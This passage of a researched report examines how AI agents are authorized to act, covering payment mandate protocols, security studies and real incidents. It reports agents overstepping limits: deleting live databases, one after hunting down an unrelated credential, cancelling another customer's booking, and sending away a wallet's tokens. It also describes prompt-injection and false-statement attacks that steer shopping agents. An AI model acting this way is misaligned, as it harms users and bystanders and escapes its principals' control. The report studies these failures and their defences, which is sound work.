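2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows the draft to the user. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and leaves. The approval expires after an hour.
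3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed order for $199.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent could not use them.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The money then moves.
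7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A user who stays can skip the open mandates and approve the finished cart.

A hash function ties these records together by turning any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Let C be the merchant's signed order, H the hash function, a the amount and p the payee. If the open mandates set a maximum a_max and a list of permitted payees P, the main tests for this purchase are:

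H(C) = the fingerprint in both closed mandates, a ≤ a_max, and p ∈ P

The merchant also checks that the items in the order are acceptable ones. Here the amount passes because 199 ≤ 200. A thief could not attach the payment to a different cart, because that cart would have a different fingerprint. None of these checks covers the agent's reasons for choosing the shoe.

Version 0.1 of AP2, from September 2025, mainly supported purchases with the user present. It had three records, the Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. The Intent Mandate could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, which software cannot reliably test. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added full support for purchases made while the user is absent, using open mandates with limits that software can test. It also added defences against the reuse of old mandates. At the same time,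 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

Scope loss and cumulative excess, both described earlier, remain possible. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it offers no standard protection against scope loss at that step. Cumulative excess can occur if an agent signs several purchases under one open mandate. The rules forbid this, but they make the shopping agent's own software responsible for preventing it. The credential provider, network and processor may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

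### The card networks' schemes and x402

The card networks are developing related schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the user authorized, for the parties to consult in a dispute. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Mastercard developed it with Google. A working group at the alliance will draw on both Verifiable Intent and AP2 for a common specification, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

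OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent a narrowly scoped card credential. On card rails, the issuer can check such a credential's merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves (Shengwei You, Joshi and colleagues, *Signed but Unbound*, 2026).

With x402, an agent pays in stablecoins without a card issuer. The agent asks a server for something, such as a data file, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A third company, the facilitator, checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain.

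The buyer's signature on an x402 payment fixes the seller and the amount but not the item. Ling and colleagues showed that a dishonest buyer could sign a payment for one item and use it to claim another at the same price. Some software also let a buyer use one payment for several simultaneous requests. These flaws mainly cost sellers money. Buyers can lose money when their agent pays for the wrong thing, because x402 has no equivalent of a card dispute.

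### What happens before the signature

A shopping agent reads product descriptions, search results and messages from merchants before it drafts a mandate. The central finding of the 2026 security analyses of AP2 is that signatures protect the mandate from later changes but don't protect the information the agent used to draft it.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. One is the poisoning of the agent's information before anyone signs. Its score averages a conventional severity rating of 8.3 and a rating of 6.5 for features specific to agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attack is known only from demonstrations:

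(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The high band starts at 7.0. These ratings are judgements about severity and give no estimate of how often such attacks will happen.

In a small study, the earliest test of this weakness, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026, *Whispers of Wealth*) built a shopping agent on version 0.1 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal runs, it ranked sensible products first. They then hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of those runs, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. In a separate attack, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten runs.

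*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested version 0.2 on a much larger scale, with Google's unmodified sample software, honest users and a malicious merchant who controlled only the text of product listings.

| What the merchant's text changed | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 50 | 90% |
| The contents of the signed cart | 50 | 56% |
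| The agent's choice between genuine products | 90 | 73% |

The agent is a confused deputy when it looks up another customer's payment details, because the merchant has no right to them. The lookup happens before a cart exists, so no mandate can cover it. Google accepted this flaw as a moderate-severity bug.

The merchant could change the agent's choice with only a false statement of fact, for example about whether a cheaper product was still available. As in the freight example, an injection filter would have nothing to catch. The resulting cart lists a real product at its real price, so it passes every check.

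Louck and colleagues refined the wording of their attacks over several rounds, so the success rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve. Their first attempts worked in 32% of runs for the lookup attack and 14% for altering carts. All three rates in the table come from small, inexpensive Gemini models.

But larger models were not reliably better at resisting false statements. Across 17 Google models, the statements' success rate ranged from 23% to 73%, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top at 67%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the more expensive product in 41% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1%, often because it offered to check the claim with the merchant first. Models can therefore resist false statements, but a buyer can't tell which ones will from their price or general ability.

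Louck and colleagues also tested the approach on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, and it never did so when the page lacked the sentence. Merchants' text normally arrives from web pages, so the existing protection worked in the less important case.

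### A purchase with valid signatures and the wrong result

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to order the cheapest coffee grinder that suits the café's machine, for no more than $600. One shop sells two suitable grinders, at $320 and $560. The page for the $560 grinder includes a false statement that the manufacturer has withdrawn the $320 one. Both are out of stock but due back overnight.

1. The agent reads the page, believes the claim and rules out the $320 grinder.
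2. It drafts open mandates for the $560 grinder, this shop and a maximum of $600.
3. The trusted surface shows these details. The owner sees a suitable grinder within the budget, approves the purchase and goes home.
4. During the night the grinder comes back into stock. The agent orders it and signs the closed mandates.
5. The shop and the payment companies run their checks, and the shop takes $560.

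| Who checks | What they compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The café owner | The proposed grinder and limit with the request | Approves, without knowing that the cheaper grinder is still on sale |
| Credential provider | The amount and payee with the open Payment Mandate | $560 is below $600, and the shop is the right payee |
| Shop | The order with the open Checkout Mandate | The grinder is on the list |
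| Payment processor | The payment token with the order | The fingerprints match |

Every signature is genuine, and the agent stayed within its permission because the owner had approved this grinder. The owner still paid $240 more than necessary. An honest shop with an outdated page could have caused the same result.

Only the owner could have noticed the mistake, but the mandate lists only the items the agent may buy, not the alternatives it rejected. The records also involve attribution loss, because they show who approved the grinder but don't have to include the sentence that led the agent to choose it.

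A similar chain could cost a company much more. If an accounts-payable agent acts on a false email about a supplier's new bank account and adds that account to the list of permitted payees, a manager may sign the list without noticing. Every later check would pass because the account was on the list, and the company would have little time to recover money sent by bank transfer.

### Tying the cart to what the shop displayed

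Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds checks outside the language model. It responds to the three attacks in different ways:

- **Payment details.** The agent no longer chooses whose details to request. The credential provider identifies the user from the login session and issues a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.
- **Cart contents.** The software records each product and price when the shop displays it. It rejects a cart with an item or price that does not match, a total that does not add up, or a payee other than the shop that showed the product.
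- **Product choice.** If the user set no budget and the agent chose a dearer product than the cheapest suitable one, the software asks the user to confirm.

The checks on payment details and carts stopped every kind of forgery in the tests without rejecting a legitimate purchase. They compare records and do simple arithmetic, so an attacker can't get past them by rewording a listing. But they accepted all 68 carts in which a false statement had changed the agent's choice, because those carts had no discrepancies to detect.

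The confirmation rule flagged all 68, but this was a limited test because every attack promoted a more expensive product, which is what the rule looks for. The rule also interrupted legitimate purchases. In 24 cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one.

Louck and colleagues recommend setting a budget to avoid these interruptions. But the café owner had set one, so under the rule as they describe it, the $560 grinder would count as approved and the owner would get no confirmation request. A budget limits the loss but doesn't show whether the agent chose well. The rule would also miss a false claim that promotes the cheapest product, which might be of poor quality. If the agent makes a purchase while the user is asleep, a confirmation request either delays the purchase or goes unanswered.

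### From the mandate to the wallet

Even a mandate that matches the user's wishes may not control the money completely. On a blockchain, the program that runs a stablecoin checks the fields that the wallet signed and knows nothing about the mandate. You and colleagues call the difference the "authority gap". Let A(M) be the set of outcomes that mandate M permits, and A(σ) the set of outcomes that someone holding the wallet's signature σ could cause. The gap is:

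A(σ) \ A(M)

This is the set of all outcomes that the signature makes possible but the mandate forbids. If the set is empty, the signature grants no authority beyond the mandate.

Researchers compared 12 ways to authorize a payment against nine kinds of limit, including the payee, the total and the expiry date. They then ran 31,800 trials on local copies of payment programs, most of them in real use, and every result matched their predictions. An unlimited token approval, which lets another account spend from the wallet, left six of the nine limits unenforced. The usual x402 payment left two unenforced: which order the payment is for, and who may submit it.

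An agent might sign a $5 payment for one market report. The signature fixes the seller, the amount and the expiry time, so a thief who copied it could not redirect the money. But the thief could submit the payment at any time before it expired, and the seller's system might count it towards a different $5 order.

In a sample of 26,653 completed payments on Base, the blockchain that x402 uses most, anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment in 98.7% of cases. The figure measures exposure and does not show that anyone exploited it.

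A simple partial remedy is to put a fingerprint of the mandate in a number that the signer can choose in each wallet signature, which ties the payment to one order. Controlling who may submit the payment usually requires an extra program between the wallet and the merchant. A prototype, Mandatelock, rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in its tests. Its transactions used 25% more computation than a transfer that only the recipient can submit, which raises the fee.

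With the prototype, the wallet's approval screen also shows the address of the intermediate program instead of the merchant's, so the user has to trust other software to explain where the money is going. Mandatelock enforces whatever mandate the user signed, so it would still pay for the café's $560 grinder.

### What mandates prevent, and how disputes work

The AP2 documentation says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. To limit what a manipulated agent can do, AP2 requires ordinary software rather than a language model to carry out the checks, and it lets a merchant that is unsure about an order require the user to return and approve it.

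The attack tests partly support this approach. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's own limits to carts that merchants had manipulated. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money, and a tight maximum amount blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither limit caught the 597 carts where the merchant had added an unwanted item without changing the total, although a strict list of acceptable items might have caught them.

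Limits on an agent's purchases work only if someone sets them. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these limits empty because the user is expected to check the cart. Developers who copy this sample would also copy its excess permission. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent sets a maximum amount and a list of payees.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much protection a limit provides. When an agent is buying a pair of trainers with a $200 maximum, the worst loss is small, so the designers' approach seems reasonable. A company agent with a list of 500 suppliers and a daily limit of $2 million could make a very costly wrong decision while staying within every limit.

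If a customer disputes a purchase, the card network can use the mandates and receipts as evidence. Recomputing the fingerprints shows whether the records belong together and whether anyone has altered them. The network can then compare what the user approved with what the merchant charged. This should settle many simple disputes, such as a claim that the user never authorized the agent or that the merchant charged too much.

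AP2 leaves the rest of the process to others, including how long each company keeps its records. The law and the payment network's rules, not AP2, determine who bears the loss. The café owner would have a difficult case, because the shop delivered the $560 grinder and the mandates prove that the owner approved it. The owner would need to show that the shop's page contained a false claim. If the shop has since corrected the page, the best evidence may be a copy that the agent happened to save.

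## Why do the same failures recur?

Most of the documented damage by AI agents has happened in software companies and consumer services. Developers gave agents write access early, and they tend to complain in public when something breaks. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to show what the agent could do, which check was missing, what damage resulted and how much anyone recovered. No attacker had taken over the agent in any of these cases.

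### Four cases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Nolan reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). The agent could write to live data while it was still developing the program, and nothing in the database enforced the freeze. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

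In April 2026, an AI agent caused a similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

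Crane had created that token only to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions, and Railway's programming interface (API) did not ask for confirmation. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients reconstruct the rest. Railway later recovered the data, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident.

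The third case is an Australian gym booking from August 2026. A man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to book fitness classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), the agent cancelled the first person's place to test whether the booking system would allow it. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved up to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not, and the other customer would have had to rejoin at the back.

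Andrew's login gave the agent legitimate access to his own bookings, but the booking system didn't check whether the reservation it was cancelling belonged to him. The system was the confused deputy because it used its power over everyone's reservations to cancel one that Andrew had no right to change.

The last case involves Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026 a stranger asked it for about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of a token to give away, then sent the wallet's entire holding of that token. Its developer, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), put the value at about $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

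Days earlier, someone had given the agent 5% of all existing tokens. The agent lost track of that gift when a tool name that was too long crashed its session, according to SolanaFloor's report on Pash's later analysis. No limit outside the model restricted how much the agent could send. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* found no indication that anyone had reversed the transfer.

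Later reports describe similar accidents in less detail. In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database that it mistook for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, 2026). In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, 2026). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such damage, and we can't tell from a count alone how often agents cause accidents. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes laboratories' agents that left their test environments and broke into outside systems.

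### Rules and data reach the model as text

A language model receives rules, requests and tool results as text in a single input, which made the attacks in the medical and shopping tests possible.

The single input explains less about the four accidents, because none involved a hidden instruction. The wallet case comes closest, since a stranger's message prompted the payment and Pash at first suspected an injection. But the agent was apparently trying to make a small gift and got the amount wrong.

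The shared input also weakens legitimate rules. PocketOS had configured its agent with explicit safety rules, and the agent's own instructions barred destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Those rules were more text for the model to weigh against the problem it was trying to solve. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is weak evidence of why the model acted, but it shows that the model had access to them.

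### Coarse permissions

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens than the one used to delete the database. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but that the setup process made it too easy to create one that covered the whole account.

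Both could be right, because a token can be limited in where it works or in what it permits. Three of the four options Abdelwahab lists differ in where the token works, which can be the whole account, one workspace or one project. Only the fourth, for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, has finer permissions that the user grants. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects, but Abdelwahab doesn't claim it would have allowed domain changes while blocking deletions.

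The same difficulty appears in critical sectors. A hospital's access token can authorize medication orders without setting a maximum dose, and one credential at a battery maker may control every battery the company has sold. Newer payment standards partly avoid this difficulty because a mandate can fix the payee and the amount, limits that Lobstar Wilde's wallet did not have.

Older systems also tend to put their safeguards on the screens that people use, but agents often work through an API instead. Railway's dashboard delayed each deletion by 48 hours so that a customer could cancel it, but the same deletion through the API happened immediately. In a hospital, a dose warning that appears on a doctor's screen might never reach anyone if an agent creates the order through a different route.

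### Borrowed credentials

Creating a separate identity for an agent and deciding what it may do takes longer than reusing a credential that already works. According to *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026), organisations commonly either confine agents to read-only access, which limits their usefulness, or give them the same high privileges as the people they serve.

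An AI agent's use of an engineer's permissions seems to have contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by GeekWire. The report's sources describe a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes parts of the report but says an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, according to The Stack.

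In finance, a borrowed credential can undo the separation of duties. A company might have one employee add suppliers, another approve invoices and a third release payments, so that no single person can pay a fake supplier. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes how an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments can combine all three jobs in one identity.

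Organizations may leave a standing credential in place because it works when nobody is logged in, as well as for convenience. Malik and colleagues run agents on Microsoft's cloud network, where each agent's authority depends on a person who is logged in. They acknowledge that this can cause trouble if an incident occurs outside working hours and no suitable person has an active session. Hospitals and grid operators work all night, so they have more reason than most to want a credential that always works.

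Borrowed credentials don't explain the gym case, however. Andrew's login was the right one for his own bookings, and the check would still have been missing if the agent had used a separate login.

### Identity without purpose

Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated deletion, so an engineer's command or a deployment script would have had the same result. The API had no information about why the caller wanted to delete the volume or why PocketOS had created the token, which was meant for web domains.

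Surapani and colleagues argue that a system needs to consider two histories before it allows an action: who passed authority to whom, and where the information behind the action came from. A receiving service often has only the last entry in the first history, the caller's credential.

Checking each action against its purpose would have helped in several cases. An access token for web domains is unlikely to be meant for a deletion, and a transfer of 52 million tokens is unlikely to be meant as a $300 gift. On the power grid, a command to open a healthy line would not match a request to disconnect the one that lightning had damaged.

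It would have helped less with the outdated referral letter or the forged freight message, because in both cases the agent's action fitted its task but relied on wrong information.

### Several companies, each with part of the control

A hospital or shipper rarely builds its own agent. One company trains the model, another turns it into a product, and a third runs the system that the agent changes. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to catch a mistake. Crane blames Cursor for weak safeguards and Railway for an API that deletes without confirmation, and leaves the role of Anthropic's model for later. In the gym case, the booking company declined to discuss specific security matters. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advised users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and online services to check properly who is using them.

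The people who could have prevented the loss often did not suffer it. Rental firms and their customers had no say over Railway's tokens, and the person at the top of the gym's waiting list had no connection with OpenClaw. Banks are already trying to make customers bear such losses. Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, reports that major US banks have told customers they may have to pay for an agent's errors. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that regulation has not yet adapted to fraud in which the agent is tricked instead of the customer.

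Split responsibility can't fully explain these failures, because Amazon had an outage even though it supplied the agent, ran the cloud service and employed the engineer. Split responsibility may matter more after a failure, because Amazon could order a fix throughout its own business, while Crane could only ask Railway for one.

### Immediate savings and rare losses

Broad access saves time on the first day, while its cost may not appear for years. Let b be the saving per task, p the chance that a task ends in a serious accident, L the loss from that accident, and s the share of the loss that falls on the organisation running the agent. Broad access pays for that organisation when

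b > p · s · L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad access saves $10 a task but carries a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of a $2 million loss. The average loss is $20 a task, twice the saving. But over 1,000 tasks, the manager has about a 99% chance of seeing $10,000 in savings and no accident. And if customers and suppliers bear 60% of the loss, the organisation's own average loss is only $8 a task, so broad access is profitable for the organisation even though it is harmful overall.

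The companies' later fixes fit this account. Replit separated its databases, Railway extended an existing 48-hour delay to its API, and Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. The companies could have taken these familiar measures earlier, but until something went wrong, the measures would have added delay and expense with no visible benefit.

The incentive is weaker where a failure would be obvious and serious. Utah still requires a practitioner to approve each prescription renewal, and California's grid operator lets its agents recommend outages but not approve them. Both could loosen these limits as the agents build up a good record, but even agents that will eventually cause a rare accident would usually have a good record until then.

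### The four sectors compared

The six failure types could occur in any of the four sectors, but the evidence is uneven. In the table, "documented" means a public account describes the failure in a working agent. "Tests" means researchers produced it in an experiment or simulation. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits the sector, though an organisation may well have had such a failure and kept it private.

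| Failure | Hospitals | Power grids | Freight | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Documented |
| Confused deputy | Tests | Plausible | Plausible | Tests |
| Scope loss | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tests |
| Stale permission | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Cumulative excess | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tests |
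| Attribution loss | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tests |

The only entry marked "documented" is Lobstar Wilde, an experimental cryptocurrency wallet, not a bank's payment system. The hospital test is also limited because it covered advice, not orders. For payments, the scope loss entry refers to wallet signatures that enforced fewer limits than the user's mandate set. The attribution loss entry refers to valid signed carts that showed no sign of the false statement behind them. The cumulative excess result comes from the simulated purchasing agents.

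There is most evidence about payments, partly because they are easy to study. A researcher can run copies of a shop and a wallet on one computer and attack them thousands of times, but can't do that to a live grid. In freight, criminals have tricked human staff in the same way they might trick an agent, so the confused deputy entry there has some basis in real events.

Hospitals may have incidents that nobody has recognised. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, did not expand its problem-reporting network to collect AI errors until August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Staff may also be using agents that the hospital never approved, and the hospital can't identify those agents in incident reports if it doesn't know about them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the use of unapproved agents as a growing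 concern.

### Shared suppliers and shared power

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several things that people had assumed would fail separately. Two hospitals in the same city, for example, may have separate staff and records but use agents that run on the same model.

Suppose each hospital's agent has a probability p of making a dangerous error on a given day, and a share β of those errors comes from something both agents use, such as a faulty model update. The chance that both agents fail on the same day is roughly

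β · p + (1 − β)² · p²

If two neighbouring hospitals use agents that each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both agents fail on the same day about once in a million days. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. A hospital in trouble can usually send patients to its neighbour, but that helps less if the neighbour has the same problem.

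Some components recur across the four cases. The gym agent ran on Opus 4.6, as Willison (2026) notes, and so did the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The wallet agent used an older version of OpenClaw, the software from the gym case, according to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), though a blockchain company's blog is a weak source. This overlap shows how quickly the same few components reach unrelated users. It doesn't show that either product is especially dangerous, because popular products will turn up in more accidents.

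Connectors, which link agents to other systems, are another shared part. A flaw in a widely used connector could affect a freight broker and a hospital on the same day, even if they used different models. Cloud services already have this problem without AI agents. In October 2025, a 15-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted the payment app Venmo along with games and social media. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

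The four sectors also depend on one another, and above all on electricity. Hospitals have backup generators, but in a long blackout they need more fuel. The fuel comes by truck, the haulier needs a way to take payment, and the payment system needs power and working data centres. Grid operators in turn depend on freight for heavy replacement parts. An agent's mistake on the grid could therefore disrupt hospitals and freight firms whose own agents were working correctly. No recorded agent accident has spread this way, but ordinary blackouts have exposed the same dependencies.

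Independent records can make recovery much easier. While Railway was still looking for the lost data, Crane helped the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. They could do this only because the agent's token did not give it access to the services that held those records.

### Old faults or a new problem?

Amazon attributes its December outage to a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. Amazon has a reason to prefer this explanation, because it sells Kiro to its cloud customers. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written on behalf of the database company Prisma, Madden (2026) makes the related argument that these accidents are failures of the tools agents use, and that people should be able to hand a database to an agent safely.

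This view has considerable merit. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and Surapani and colleagues accept that no individual principle in their review is new. The four accidents also had well-known remedies that don't depend on AI. Separate test data would have protected Replit's customer, and a delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS. The gym's software needed to check who owned a booking, and the wallet needed a maximum payment.

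The accidents would still have been much less likely with older software. A fixed script would have stopped with an error message when it hit PocketOS's mismatched credential, but the agent went looking for another one. Anyone with the right skills could have found the gym's flaw, but few people inspect a booking system's code to move up a waiting list. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) expects AI systems to find and exploit whatever weaknesses exist.

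Malik and colleagues saw similar behaviour in more than 20 agents over eight months. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions, often because the model had hallucinated an ability. The access system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, and the researchers report no unauthorized changes. They built that system themselves, so an outside check would be useful. Conventional access control worked in this case, but it had to stop attempts that a fixed script would not have made.

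Incident reports can't show whether agents cause more accidents than people, because the reports leave out changes that went well. A fair test would compare accidents per million changes for agents, staff and scripts with similar access.

Even without it, Amazon and Madden are largely right about the remedies. But the claim that there is "nothing new" makes an organisation's past record seem more reassuring than it is. An overbroad token may have sat in a file for years without causing harm because no employee went looking for it and no script could. Once an agent can search the same files, those years without harm are poor evidence that the token is safe.

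## Can permissions be made narrow enough?

If the token that PocketOS's agent found had covered only web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Researchers and a few companies now build systems that issue permissions this narrow, one task at a time, and refuse everything else. In tests, these systems stop most attacks while preserving most of the agents' usefulness. The systems work best when someone can state in advance what a task requires, which often isn't possible.

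### An identity for the agent and a token for the task

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that each agent should have its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's login, and that this identity should grant no authority without a user's delegation. Surapani and colleagues separate the credential that proves which program is running from the authority to take an action. A system issues that authority only after checking the user, the rules and the requested call.

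The access-control system that Malik and colleagues described in July 2026, which governs agents on Microsoft's cloud network, combines the agent's identity with the user's:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the circumstances allow

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. An agent working for a senior engineer doesn't gain all of the engineer's powers, and the same agent working for a trainee can't do anything the trainee couldn't do alone. The circumstances might allow changes only during an active incident, and to at most ten devices.

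A task token narrows this further. In the earlier invoice case, a manager asked for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and a stranger's message led the agent to make a payment. A token for the manager's request might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Holder | The inbox agent, in this session only |
| Acting for | The manager |
| Action | Read |
| Resource | Messages in the invoice inbox |
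| Purpose | Summarise invoices |
| Expiry | 10 minutes after issue |
| Calls allowed | 50 |
| Further delegation | One step |
| Log reference | The entry that records why the system issued the token |

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses most of these fields. The system signs each token, so an agent can't edit it. The paper's sample rule for sending money is much tighter. The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance.

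Such a token is a capability in Hardy's sense, and it replaces the ambient authority of a general credential. It still has to be specific, because a capability for a whole email service would permit far too much, as Surapani and colleagues point out. They found no agent system that applies the approach all the way from the user to the final service.

When the agent delegates work, the sub-agent receives a new token derived from the first. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. In AgentCap, the new token (marked ′) is valid only if

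a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

A sub-agent could therefore get ten of the fifty reads for five minutes, but never a payment. The rule can't narrow access from the whole inbox to a single message, however, because the resource has to stay the same. Muruaga's more flexible rule keeps only the resources and actions that appear in both the parent's scope and the sub-agent's role, and applies every prohibition from either. Tomašev and colleagues give an example of this kind of narrowing, from a token for a shared drive to read access to one project's folder.

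### The refused payment

With task tokens, the invoice case runs differently:

1. The manager asks for a summary, and the system issues the read-only token.
2. The agent reads the stranger's message. The software that runs the agent labels the text as untrusted.
3. The model follows the message and asks the finance sub-agent to pay $450.
4. The sub-agent requests the payment, with a token derived from the manager's.
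5. The policy enforcement point finds that this token covers only reading, and refuses.
6. The agent receives an error message and finishes the summary.

The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Manager → inbox agent → finance sub-agent |
| Requested action | Pay $450 to an account not on the supplier list |
| Token presented | Read messages in the invoice inbox |
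| Content behind the request | Message 14, from an outside sender |
| Decision | Refused |
| Reason | The token does not include payments |

This entry restores the attribution lost in the original case, because it shows both whose task it was and which message prompted the payment. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar refusal for a calendar assistant, and stress that it doesn't depend on recognising that the text is hostile. The system would also refuse if the model had misread the manager's request.

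AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. With the default settings, three refusals in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the agent's permissions. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it might also let a stranger shut down a hospital's agent by sending it three suspicious messages.

### Prompt, runtime or receiving system

The same rule, that this task includes no payments, has different effects in different places.

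| Where the rule is | What happens to the $450 payment | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | It goes through if the model follows the stranger's message | The rule is only more text for the model to weigh |
| In the agent's runtime | The runtime refuses it, using the manager's request and the label on the message | A sub-agent with its own credential calls the payment service directly |
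| In the payment service, which receives only a credential | It goes through, as an ordinary payment by a valid sub-agent | The service has no information about the task |
| In the payment service, which receives the chain of tokens | The service refuses it, because the chain starts with a read-only token | Some program along the way doesn't pass the chain on |

An organisation therefore needs one check in the runtime and another in the receiving system. The second is harder to get because the payment service often belongs to another company, which would have to change its software.

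### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their review and rate ten types of mechanism against each. They also rate two setups that an organisation can deploy today: a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with OAuth (the common standard for delegated tokens) and Amazon's Bedrock Agents (a cloud service for running agents).

| Requirement | Best rating for any mechanism | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
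|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every call traces back through a verified chain of principals | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |
| 2. Delegation is explicit about actions, objects, recipients, time and purpose | Substantial | Substantial | Partial |
| 3. No step passes on more authority than it received | Complete | None | None |
| 4. The task limits what actions add up to | Partial | None | None |
| 5. Permission ends when the task does | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
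| 6. A control outside the model checks every call | Complete | Substantial | Substantial |
| 7. Logs resist tampering and lead to a person | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |

The two "complete" ratings cover less than they appear to. Capability systems guarantee that authority shrinks, but the evidence for using them throughout an agent system is still conceptual. A sandbox controls every file and network connection, but it cannot determine whether the user's task justifies an email. Even Bedrock's "substantial" rating for the first requirement means that a call can be traced to the agent's role, not to the person who made the request.

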